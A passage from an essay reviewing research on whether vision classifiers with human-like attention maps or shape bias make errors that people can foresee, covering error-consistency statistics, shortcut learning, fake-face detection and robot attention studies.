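One conclusion a sceptic could draw from these objections is that likeness to human vision does make failures easier to foresee, but that present maps measure it too crudely and researchers should build better tools. Fel has partly done this. In *Sparks of Explainability*, he pursues the possibility that maps reveal too little by developing CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters. Comparing concepts could, in principle, distinguish a model that responds to an object's lightness from one that responds to an edge. Comparing errors would examine the model's behaviour directly, without first establishing what the model uses.

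The other conclusion is that researchers should measure foreseeability directly instead of using likeness to humans as a proxy for it. People already live with many things that fail in ways humans don't. A driver, for example, can know that an old car won't start on damp mornings. On this view, foreseeability depends on whether the pattern of failure is simple enough to learn and stable enough to be worth learning.

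In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what makes a system's pattern of errors learnable. The system's error boundary, as they call it, separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. The boundary is *parsimonious* if a short rule describes it, and *stochastic* if the rule holds only some of the time.

The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin advised them on whether each object was defective. They could accept its advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that worked out the correct answer but earned them nothing. The researchers chose at random which kinds of object counted as defective, so players could not judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

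Nothing about these failures was human-like. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player learned to override it on small red circles, then made costly mistakes on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour was irrelevant. After about 45 rounds, the player made far fewer mistakes. Across the experiment, players scored higher when one rule described the errors ("red squares") than when they had to learn two ("red squares or small circles"). They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features.

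Noise in Marvin's errors also mattered. In some versions, Marvin was occasionally right where the rule predicted an error but never wrong anywhere else, and the share of players making the best choice rose with practice. In another, Marvin was wrong 85 per cent of the time when the rule applied and 15 per cent of the time when it didn't, and the share stayed close to 50 per cent. The payments may partly explain this result. When the rule didn't apply, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players lost very little by refusing it.

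Stability matters because people learn these patterns from experience. Bansal and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that an update can make a system more accurate but make the team of person and system perform worse, if the new version fails on inputs where people had learned to trust the old one. Human-like models have this problem too, unless each new version is human-like in the same way.

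Marvin's errors were far easier to describe than an image classifier's are likely to be, because the researchers wrote the rules using two or three features that every player could see. A network that works from raw pixels may have no such rule. Bansal and colleagues point out that if inputs that differ for the system look the same to a person, its errors will seem random to that person even when they follow a strict rule. Human-like perception could therefore help, since a model that relied on the same features as people would be more likely to have an error boundary that people could describe. But this would have to be checked for each model, and a model with inhuman errors on a few well-marked kinds of image might still be easier to predict.

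To learn from experience, a person must also see the model fail many times and be told the right answer each time. Those failures are acceptable when the model is identifying herons in pictures, but not when it is interpreting the road for a car. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers instead test how a system performs on different groups of cases and give users a short description of what they find. It is still unclear how far such methods can go. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

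### Models that could exist and models that training produces

Those who favour human-like models can reasonably reply that the toy examples prove only that a troublesome model could exist, not that anyone would end up with one. Models A and B are impossible to tell apart only because the second pixel was 0 in both training images. A single training image at (0.4, 0.6), labelled positive, would have exposed B. ImageNet's many photographs vary in lighting, pose, background and much else, so a network that used the right region in a perverse way would get many of them wrong. Ordinary training also penalises large weights, which tends to discourage steep waves between one photograph and the next.

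Some evidence also supports inferring a model's behaviour from a human-like map. Harmonized networks came closer to the Clicktionary maps, which they had not trained on, and the harmonized ViT's accuracy curve was nearly human. Neither result would be expected if matching the maps constrained the networks only on the mapped photographs.

The reply has limits. Training images can rule out only the differences that they happen to contain, which is why a shortcut such as the wires above the trams can survive any amount of training. Nor is the trouble with maps confined to invented models: Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on eight standard datasets, including image classification, and found that the methods could fail there as well. Still, a map could be a useful guide to most of the networks that people actually train even though it guarantees nothing about any of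 them. Whether it is depends on several points of fact:

- whether models with human-like maps fail on the same images as people, and give the same wrong answers;
- whether training on human attention maps improves performance on images unlike the training photographs, where the maps impose no direct constraint;
- whether changes too slight for people to notice can still alter these models' answers;
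- whether models trained to withstand such changes sort images into categories as people do;
- how often a model relies on a shortcut that its map does not reveal;
- whether people predict the failures of a human-like model better than those of an equally accurate model that is less human-like;
- whether a human-looking map helps people to reject wrong answers or persuades them to accept more of them.

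## Whether human-aligned models make the same mistakes as people

A warden can use their own eyesight to foresee a classifier's errors only if the classifier tends to miss the herons that the warden would miss. Researchers measure how far models do this by showing people and models the same pictures and comparing their errors. The largest comparisons leave out harmonized models but include models that resemble people in other ways, such as preferring shape to texture. They can therefore still test the premise that shared strategies lead to shared errors.

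### Measuring shared failures

Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by luck alone, since both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*, corrected for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

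Observed agreement is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the share on which independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree by chance.

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 images right. By chance, they would both be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, so expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 86 images, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. They then share three of their ten failures, compared with one by chance. κ would be 1 if they failed on the same ten images and −0.11 if they shared no failures. Now suppose one observer is a model and the other is a person who expects the model to fail wherever they do. At a κ of 0.22, the person would foresee three of the model's ten errors and predict seven that don't occur.

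Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer another way to interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If one of two equally accurate observers copied some of the other's responses and answered independently the rest of the time, κ would be the share of responses copied.

κ has two limitations that matter here. It ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so a person who calls a blurred heron a crane and a model that calls it a bicycle count as agreeing. It also cannot be high when the observers differ greatly in accuracy. If a person gets 90 per cent of images right and a model 60 per cent, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the model fails on every image that the person fails on.

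### What researchers found in 2020 and 2021

Ordinary photographs produce few errors to compare, so researchers mostly use altered ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann took existing data from ten people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories. The pictures were silhouettes, line drawings and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers gave the same pictures to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and to CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual pathway. On the cue-conflict images, the average values of κ included these:

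| Observers compared | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks failed on the same inputs as one another far more than people did, and their failures were only weakly related to people's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

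The low κ between people and networks partly reflects the gap in their accuracy. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct only if it named the shape, which people did about 78 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 18 per cent. With accuracies that far apart, κ could have averaged only about 0.12, even if ResNet-50 had failed on every image that each person failed on. Its actual value was more than half of that. A human supervisor would still not have foreseen most of ResNet-50's failures, because it got about four images in five wrong and people got most of those right.

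The table also shows how much people differ from one another. If two people each get 775 of 1,000 images right, a κ of 0.331 means they share about 108 of their 225 failures, compared with the 51 expected by chance. Even a model that resembled the warden as closely as another person does would fail on many pictures the warden found easy.

The highest κ between any two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. The DenseNet-121 design later had the most human-like maps in Fel and colleagues' comparison, yet it tended to fail on the same images as ResNet-18, an ordinary network. This is a weak test of the premise, because even DenseNet-121's maps were far from human. On unmodified photographs, where people and networks were both about 96 per cent accurate, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people, although this result is based on only two human observers.

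A larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human answers. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people saw each image only briefly.

On five of the 17 sets of altered images (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), the models that performed best also made the most human-like errors. On the other 12, which included noise, low contrast and rotation, the better models did not make more human-like errors, and the gap in error consistency between models and people remained large.

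Models trained on very large datasets came closest to human behavior. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text, was the most human-like overall. On sketches, a few such models shared more errors with people than with standard networks, which no model had done before. But a large dataset was not enough by itself. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people but had low error consistency with them.

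Linsley and colleagues later found that the most human-like maps came from an adversarially trained network, which makes such models especially relevant to the argument from maps. The 2021 study included five versions of ResNet-50, one without adversarial training and four with increasing amounts of it. The more of this training a version had, the more it preferred shape to texture, as people do. Yet on sketches these models made the same sorts of errors as other networks, and stronger training made them worse at handling noise and other distortions. Turning the images by 90 degrees caused a 50 per cent drop in accuracy. Linsley and colleagues measured the maps of different networks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with human-like maps will also make human-like errors.

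A model's training data seems to affect which mistakes it makes more than its design does. On line drawings, error consistency (κ) was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between that ResNet-50 and another trained on images whose textures had been replaced with the styles of paintings. Geirhos and colleagues hypothesize that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. If they are right, a training penalty that changes which parts of an image a model relies on may leave many of its errors in place, because the pictures and labels are the same.

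### The evidence since 2025

Both of these studies paid too little attention to the uncertainty in the κ values they reported. Klein and colleagues re-analysed the 2021 data by repeatedly drawing trials at random, with replacement, and recalculating κ. The spread of the results shows how much κ depends on which images were used. In their simulations, the 95 per cent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 data.

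In this check, people were still more consistent with each other than models were with people, averaged over all the image sets. The overall order of the models also changed little between redrawings. But many differences between particular models were too uncertain to rely on, since every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, on images hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent. They also point out that comparisons between people have an advantage, because people's accuracies are closer to each other than to the models'.

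In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reused the human data from 2021 with 31 models, but sorted the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. A single type of distortion can range from barely noticeable to so strong that people can only guess. Pooling all the levels therefore mixes informative images with ones on which agreement between people and models means nothing. They left out the levels at which people were guessing and analysed moderate and severe distortions separately.

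No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, on either moderate or severe distortions. Models trained on images with text (versions of CLIP, and a similar model called BLIP) were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on moderate distortions, but less on severe ones, where their agreement often fell almost to zero. A classifier's mistakes may therefore become much less human-like as conditions worsen, for example when light mist turns to thick fog.

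Xu and colleagues also measured whether people and models give the same answer when both are wrong. These results were more favourable. Under moderate distortion, several models agreed with people on the wrong label almost as often as people agreed with each other. Some distortions seem to mislead people and models in the same way. This helps a person predict which wrong answer a model will give, the most demanding grade of foresight, but only for pictures that the person also gets wrong. On low-contrast images the pattern reversed, and observers who failed on the same images often gave different wrong labels.

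Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable, but they did not ask anyone to predict a model's answers.

Some evidence also supports the weakest grade of foresight, knowing which kinds of picture are risky. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small, undistorted photographs in ten categories. The classifiers had learned from labels that people assigned, including mistaken ones, so they could have picked up human errors. Even so, their mistakes resembled one another's more than people's.

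The classifiers did worse on the images that people took longest to label or disagreed about most. When the classifiers were less confident, their accuracy fell steeply, but people's fell only slightly. A person who finds an image difficult therefore has good reason to distrust the classifier's answer, but finding it easy is a much weaker reason to trust the classifier, because people easily label many of the images that classifiers get wrong. Liu and colleagues used this difference by combining the answers of people and machines, which gave better results than using either alone or combining two machines.

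Models have also become so good at handling distortion that people can expect them to fail where they would succeed. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on unusual distortions that were unlikely to appear in their training data, and the best models matched or slightly surpassed people. When something covered part of the object or changed the brightness, the models were usually more accurate than people. In those cases, a supervisor who overruled the model whenever a picture looked unrecognizable would reject many correct answers. People still beat every model when the distortion was a dense pattern of vertical lines.

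Comparable figures for the large models that now answer questions about pictures are hard to find. CLIP and BLIP, the models Xu and colleagues used, are much earlier systems. *DistortBench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, since it tested whether people and newer models could name the distortion applied to an image, rather than what the image showed. Rotation was easy for both. People recognised the smeared look left by excessive noise removal 83 per cent of the time, against an average of 26 per cent for the models. The human figures come from only three people and 256 images, spread over 27 distortions. A model could also recognise an object even if it failed to name the distortion.

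Another favourable result comes from generative classifiers, which reuse a program that makes pictures from descriptions. The classifier works out how well the program can account for a picture under each possible label, then picks the label that fits best. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) reported that these classifiers make errors resembling people's. Nobody had trained them to match human attention maps, which suggests that changing a model's task may bring its errors closer to people's without any record of where people look.

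### Giving models a human preference for shape

The preference for shape over texture is a useful test of the premise because researchers can train a model to have it and then check whether the model makes human-like errors. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced cue-conflict images, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People tended to answer "aeroplane", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "clock". Training a network on images repainted in different styles pushes it towards shape, because texture becomes a poor guide to the label.

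Relying more on shape makes a network's errors more like people's, at least on the same kind of image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared four networks that chose the shape in 20.5, 21.4, 34.7 and 81.4 per cent of their decisions. Their error consistency with people (κ) was 0.066, 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195, respectively. The last value is almost three times the first, but well below the 0.331 between people.

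Some of the rise in κ comes from how the test is scored. Naming the shape counts as correct, so a network that switches from texture to shape also becomes more accurate, and as its accuracy approaches people's, the maximum possible κ rises. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a network that now finds the same images difficult as people do from one that has only started naming the shape.

A preference for shape does not reliably make a model more robust either. The adversarially trained models strongly preferred shape but coped worse with distortion. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) survey earlier work and report that training on repainted images may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape, and that neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicts how well a model copes with new kinds of image.

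Burgert and colleagues also question whether the original test measured a preference for texture. The clock texture on the aeroplane contains pieces of shape, such as fragments of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time from pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt fine shape, for example, they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which left the texture intact. To disrupt texture, they smoothed the surfaces but preserved the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

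An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, which suggests that it did not rely heavily on texture. It kept only 28 per cent when the squares of the image were shuffled, while people kept 76 per cent. The older network therefore differed from people mainly in depending too much on small-scale shape. On the shuffled images, the same design trained by modern methods kept 62 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65 per cent.

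A supervisor who had learned from the 2019 result that networks rely on texture would have wrongly expected smoothing these pictures to cause trouble and shuffling them to cause none. Smoothing did little harm, but shuffling severely reduced the older network's accuracy. Even a correct account of which cues networks rely on may not carry over to other applications, since Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Their figures are also averages, so a modern network and a person who lose similar amounts of accuracy when the squares are shuffled could still be failing on different pictures.

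### Measures of human-likeness that disagree

Different ways of being human-like do not always go together, so it matters which one a developer measures. CORnet-S, for example, was then regarded as the best available model of the primate visual system because it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares models with measurements of brain activity and behaviour. But it made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, and its κ with people was no higher. Across the networks that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann examined, κ was at most weakly related to any of Brain-Score's six measures.

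The adversarially trained networks have human-like maps and a preference for shape, but they handle distortion poorly. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, vision transformers were often among the most accurate models, but their errors were the least human-like under moderate distortion.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because two imprecise measures of the same quality can rank models differently. Klein and colleagues showed that κ can be so imprecise that any of the top ten models in Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency might have been the second best. But noise cannot explain the result for CORnet-S, whose κ was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. That difference is far too large for a comparison that used 1,280 images per person.

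So a developer who wants a classifier that fails the way people do cannot safely choose one by its maps, its preference for shape or its resemblance to the brain. For the wildlife camera, a more direct check would be to have several people label about a thousand difficult pictures from that camera and compare their mistakes with the classifier's.

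## Whether training on human attention maps helps with unfamiliar images

A classifier that doesn't share the warden's mistakes might still cope better than an ordinary one when conditions change. If it recognises herons by the bill, it should recognise one in a dry field, as the warden would rightly expect. Researchers can test this by training models on human attention maps and evaluating them on out-of-distribution images. The harmonizer's gains in accuracy were measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether it helps with unfamiliar images.

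### How a map can remove a shortcut

Suppose that in the training photographs every heron stands in water with its bill visible, and every other bird stands on grass. Let b be 1 if a heron's bill is visible and w be 1 if there is water, with each 0 otherwise. A classifier computes the score 0.5b + 1.5w − 1 and answers "heron" if the score is above zero. It gets every training picture right, since herons score 1 and other birds score −1. But a heron in a dry field scores −0.5 even with its bill visible, so the classifier misses it.

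Adding a penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the bird will push the weight on water towards zero, and the category loss will raise the weight on the bill to compensate. If the classifier ends up with the score 2b − 1, it gives every training picture the same score as before, but the heron in the dry field now scores 1. The benefit appears only on the unfamiliar picture, so a test on more pictures of herons in ponds would have missed it.

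Training on human attention maps can help with unfamiliar images only if the classifier's shortcut lies outside the region that people mark and changes in the new conditions. If the classifier fails because of rain on the lens, teaching it to ignore the water around a heron won't help. The background can also be useful evidence. When a heron is so far away that it is only a grey speck, the water around it is a good reason to guess "heron", and a classifier that has learned to ignore water will do worse.

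In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) found that a penalty of this kind helped with one shortcut but not another. Both experiments used altered versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the first, a grey patch at the edge of each training image indicated the digit. An ordinary network got 52.8 per cent of the test images right. A method called Right for the Right Reasons, which penalises saliency gradients outside the marked region, raised this to 99.0 per cent. In the second experiment, each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were reassigned for the test. The ordinary network and the penalised one both got 0.1 per cent right. The colour was part of the digit itself, so penalising gradients outside the digit did not stop the network from relying on it.

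Yang and colleagues reached about 65 per cent on the coloured digits with their own method, which takes its target maps from a model trained on images and text instead of from people. For this experiment they also trimmed each map to a thin band along the digit's outline, to steer the network towards shape. That fix is sensible if you already know that colour is the problem, but the warden would have to guess which shortcut the classifier has found.

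### Shortcuts that have no place of their own

Even a shortcut unrelated to the object may be spread over the whole picture. For example, two hospital scanners may produce images that differ slightly everywhere.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began by assuming that models which generalise well would have saliency maps centred on the medically relevant region. They trained networks in several ways that discourage the use of anything outside a marked region. They then measured the overlap between the model's map and the region (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) and the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A model can score well below 0.5 if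 it relies on a shortcut whose link to the disease is reversed in the test.

The assumption held on synthetic images. The networks had to tell one cross from two, but a small box in a corner revealed the answer during training and moved to the opposite corner for the test. The ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, the worst possible score, so it had relied on the box. Methods that made the networks rely less on the box improved the score, and across the trained networks, a better-placed map was associated with better performance.

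On chest X-rays, this relationship disappeared. In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90 per cent of the training images that showed it came from one camera angle. In the test images, most of the pneumonia cases came from the other angle. Boxes on the images marked the signs of disease. These are the average results over ten training runs:

| Training method | AUC | Overlap of the saliency gradient with the boxes |
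|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on saliency gradients outside the boxes | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Same internal response whether or not the surroundings are scrambled | 0.68 | 0.08 |

When the images changed, the network with the best map did no better than guessing, though that was still better than being misled. The network that coped best with the change had a slightly worse map than the ordinary network, so a doctor who chose between them by their maps would have picked the wrong one.

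The penalty did better in a second X-ray experiment, on enlarged hearts. The patients came from two collections, one of which supplied most of the sick patients in training but few of those in the test. Penalising gradients outside a central circle raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 and improved the overlap. But simply scrambling the pixels outside the circle during training raised the AUC to 0.77, while the overlap fell slightly. The results of scrambling varied a lot between runs.

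Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a detector from pixels inside the marked region and still respond to similar pixels outside it. The marked region may also contain shortcuts. They caution that their datasets were small, that the real ones were all medical, and that the training and test data differed severely. Their results still support one part of the reasoning about shortcuts. When camera angle carried no information about pneumonia, none of the methods improved on ordinary training, and several did worse.

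### Fake faces, and whether the human maps deserve the credit

The best evidence of a gain from human maps comes from programs that detect computer-generated faces. Each image generator leaves its own traces, so a detector trained on one generator's fakes may miss another's. For *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) asked 363 people to say which face in a pair was real and to highlight the regions that supported their answer. People were right 69.2 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only the highlights from correct answers and combined them into one map per image. This gave them 1,821 training images, about half of them fake.

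They then trained four standard networks with a loss that gave equal weight to predicting the correct label and to matching the network's own map to the human map. The network's map came from its last layer of image filters, weighted by how much each filter contributed to the answer. They trained each network ten times with the human maps and ten times without, then tested the networks on 100,000 real faces and 100,000 fakes from each of six generators.

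Detection improved in most cases. For example, on fake images generated by ProGAN, the average AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.785 for the Inception v3 network and from 0.580 to 0.702 for DenseNet121.

The training fakes included some from StyleGAN2, one of the six generators that Boyd and colleagues describe as unseen, and another of the six is a close variant of it. The other four generators are the fairer test. Testing four networks on each gives 16 comparisons, and the human maps raised the AUC in 13 of them, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. Some of the changes were small compared with the variation between training runs. On fakes from StarGANv2, no network trained with human maps did much better than guessing.

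The researchers also trained the networks on seven times as many images without human maps. This worked better than the human maps in four cases, all involving StyleGAN2 or its variant, and never on the other four generators. More images from the same sources could therefore help a network detect fakes from those sources, but the human maps helped more when the fakes came from elsewhere, as one would expect if the maps had kept the network from relying on a shortcut.

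It is less certain that the benefit came from human judgement. Whatever the maps show, a training penalty can help by stopping a network from fitting its training images too closely, which was a real danger with only 1,821 images. Boyd and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by replacing the human maps with automatically drawn outlines of the facial features, which helped less. But the outlines also differ from the human maps in shape and extent. A stricter control would use maps that look like human ones but are wrong for the image.

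Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran such a control on visual question answering, in which a program answers a written question about a picture. These programs often ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training set are yellow, a program can answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana. The VQA-CPv2 test set exposes this by changing which answers are common for each type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by training the program to depend on the relevant parts of the picture. HINT identified those parts from human attention maps, and SCR identified them from people's written explanations.

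Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance values turned upside down, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, and then with random values:

| Regions used in training | Accuracy with HINT (%) | Accuracy with SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The opposite of people's choice | 48.0 | 49.2 |
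| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Programs trained on sensible regions and programs trained on senseless ones were both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of questions. The gain seems to have come from disrupting the programs' reliance on answers that were common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to between 70 and 76 per cent, and these programs did worse than the original on a different test set, where the common answers stayed the same. Another program was trained without human input, using a crude penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. It reached 48.9 per cent on the main test, where the common answers changed.

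Programs trained on the human regions depended on relevant regions more often than the others did. But even with HINT, only about 30 per cent of the correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. The training had only partly achieved its aim, so the result can't show how a program would perform if it had fully learned to rely on the relevant regions.

A later study, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), makes the related objection that both training and testing in this field include many questions for which the program never receives the relevant visual information, which would hide any benefit. In one training set, the usual way of matching regions to objects marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. The result also may not carry straight over to image classifiers, because the shortcut here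 lay in the wording of the question, and the picture had no distracting patch for a map to steer the program away from.

Even so, any claim that training on human attention maps makes a model more robust now needs a comparison with training on wrong maps. The fake-face result is encouraging, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the gain came from what people highlighted.

### When attention changes and robustness does not

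Knights adjusted the attention weights of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google, to bring its attention maps closer to the human maps in SALICON. As a control, he trained a second copy the same way but shuffled the human maps between images. The first copy's maps became more human-like than the second's, so where people had looked in each image made a difference.

Training on human attention maps made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy. Knights tested the model on ImageNet, on ImageNet-C at its highest level of distortion, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. He reported Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the data would be if the tuned and original models were equally accurate than if they differed. The factors were 222 for ImageNet, 242.8 for ImageNet-C and 89 for ObjectNet, all strong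 evidence of no difference.

Knights presents this as good news, since the model became more human-like without performing worse. It is mildly disappointing for anyone who hoped human-like attention would help with unfamiliar images, but only mildly, because the training left little room for improvement. One part of the loss penalised the tuned model whenever its final summary of an image differed from the original model's, and the part of the model that turns this summary into a category stayed fixed. A model that incurred no such penalty on any image would give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes.

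The change in attention was also small. People concentrate their attention more than the original model did, and tuning closed about a tenth of that gap. It closed about a seventh of the gap between people and the model in how strongly they favour living things over objects. SALICON's free-viewing maps are a weaker guide than ClickMe's to what identifies an object.

When Knights applied a similar procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. The correlation between its attention maps and the human ones also fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. Since the maps became less human-like, the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to human-like attention, and the result is weak evidence about whether a convolutional network with more human-like maps would be more robust.

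Ponnock's experiment with students that copied a teacher network's attention gives a closer look at the link between attention and robustness. These students trained on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories. Ponnock compared them with students that started from the teacher's weights and students trained from scratch, using three training runs of each kind. The unfamiliar images included sketches, artworks, and photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers misclassify them. Ponnock measured robustness by dividing a network's accuracy on these images by its accuracy on familiar ones, so a network that got 40 per cent of unfamiliar images and 80 per cent of familiar ones right would score 0.5.

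At first, the students that copied attention scored lower than those that inherited the teacher's weights, by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018 in the three runs. Much of this gap came from stopping their training too soon, and it shrank to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011 once they completed all 300 passes through the training data.

Attention developed much faster than robustness. In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, one of the main measures of attention reached its final value by pass 24, but robustness was still reaching new highs at pass 294. Ponnock suggests that a student model can copy the location of the teacher's attention but must learn for itself what to detect there, and that robustness depends mostly on this learning. He inferred this by ruling out the alternatives and did not measure what the students had learned to detect.

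Copying attention may still have some effect on robustness. Students that copied attention and completed their training scored about 0.49 for robustness, while students trained from scratch scored about 0.42. Both groups started from random weights, so copying good attention may well have helped the students learn better features. Some of the difference may reflect the copying students' higher accuracy on familiar images, which was about 88 per cent compared with 85. The advantage also didn't extend to the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-C, where the copying students scored about 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 of the one student trained from scratch that Ponnock tested.

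Different patches of an image may all draw information from the same few places, and Ponnock had predicted that reducing this overlap would make the students more robust. He then tested this directly by adding a training penalty at four strengths. The penalty reduced the overlap by up to half the difference between the students that copied attention and those that inherited weights. Among students of equal accuracy, the average change in robustness stayed within one percentage point at every strength and showed no trend.

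With only three runs at each strength, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. Ponnock also changed only one property of attention, in one direction. The students' attention still matched the teacher's very closely, so the experiment did not test the effect of moving a network's attention from the background to the object, which is what training on human maps should do. The teacher network had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which did not encourage it to attend as people do. Larger networks and the full set of ImageNet categories might give different results.

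### Robots that ignore the clutter

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer, then changed the lighting or the surface of the table. Each arm's controller viewed the scene through a ready-made vision network. Across seven vision transformers used in this way, controllers succeeded more often in the changed scenes when more of the transformer's attention fell on the robot arm and the objects it had to handle, with a correlation of 0.81.

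A correlation like this could help an engineer choose a vision network for a new robot, even if attention on the objects isn't what makes the robot succeed. But it can't show that moving a network's attention would improve its performance. The seven transformers had learned from different images in different ways, and whatever made one of them attend to the right objects may also have given it better features. Narrow attention, wherever it fell, predicted success slightly better than attention on the objects did, with a correlation of −0.87 between the spread of attention and the success rate. The two measures are hard to separate, because a network that attends closely to the objects will usually have narrow attention too.

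Tsagkas and colleagues also went beyond correlation. They left the vision network unchanged and added a small layer that learned, from demonstrations of the task, which parts of the image to use. A real robot then had to put a small box in a tin can. On a clear table, it succeeded about equally often with the layer (85.0 per cent) and without it (87.5 per cent). With everyday objects scattered around as distractions, it succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time with the layer and 17.5 per cent without it.

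The experiment tests the layer as a whole, and the layer also changes what information reaches the controller, replacing a single summary of the entire image with a weighted mixture of local details. In simulation, the layer did not improve performance in changed scenes for two of the transformers, whose training had emphasised the image as a whole. Still, the robot result fits the reasoning about shortcuts better than the X-ray result does, because the distractions sat on the table beside the box, where attention could leave them out, whereas a difference in camera angle affects the whole body. No one gave the robot a human attention map, so a person watching it would have to hope that it had learned to use the regions a person would choose.

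### Teaching similarity instead of location

Besides attention maps, which show a network where to look, networks can learn from people's judgements about which things are alike. AligNet, a method that Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses such judgements. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the researchers first adjusted a large vision model to agree with people's judgements about pictures of objects. They then used that model to produce human-like similarity scores for millions of synthetic images, and trained other networks on those scores. People may group a dog with a fish because both are alive, even though they look nothing alike, and the method is meant to teach networks to group things as people do.

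The reported gains on unfamiliar images are larger than any in the studies of maps on ordinary photographs. The Decoder reports that accuracy more than doubled on some tests of generalisation and robustness, and rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that Ponnock also used. These are the best results, so the typical gain will have been smaller.

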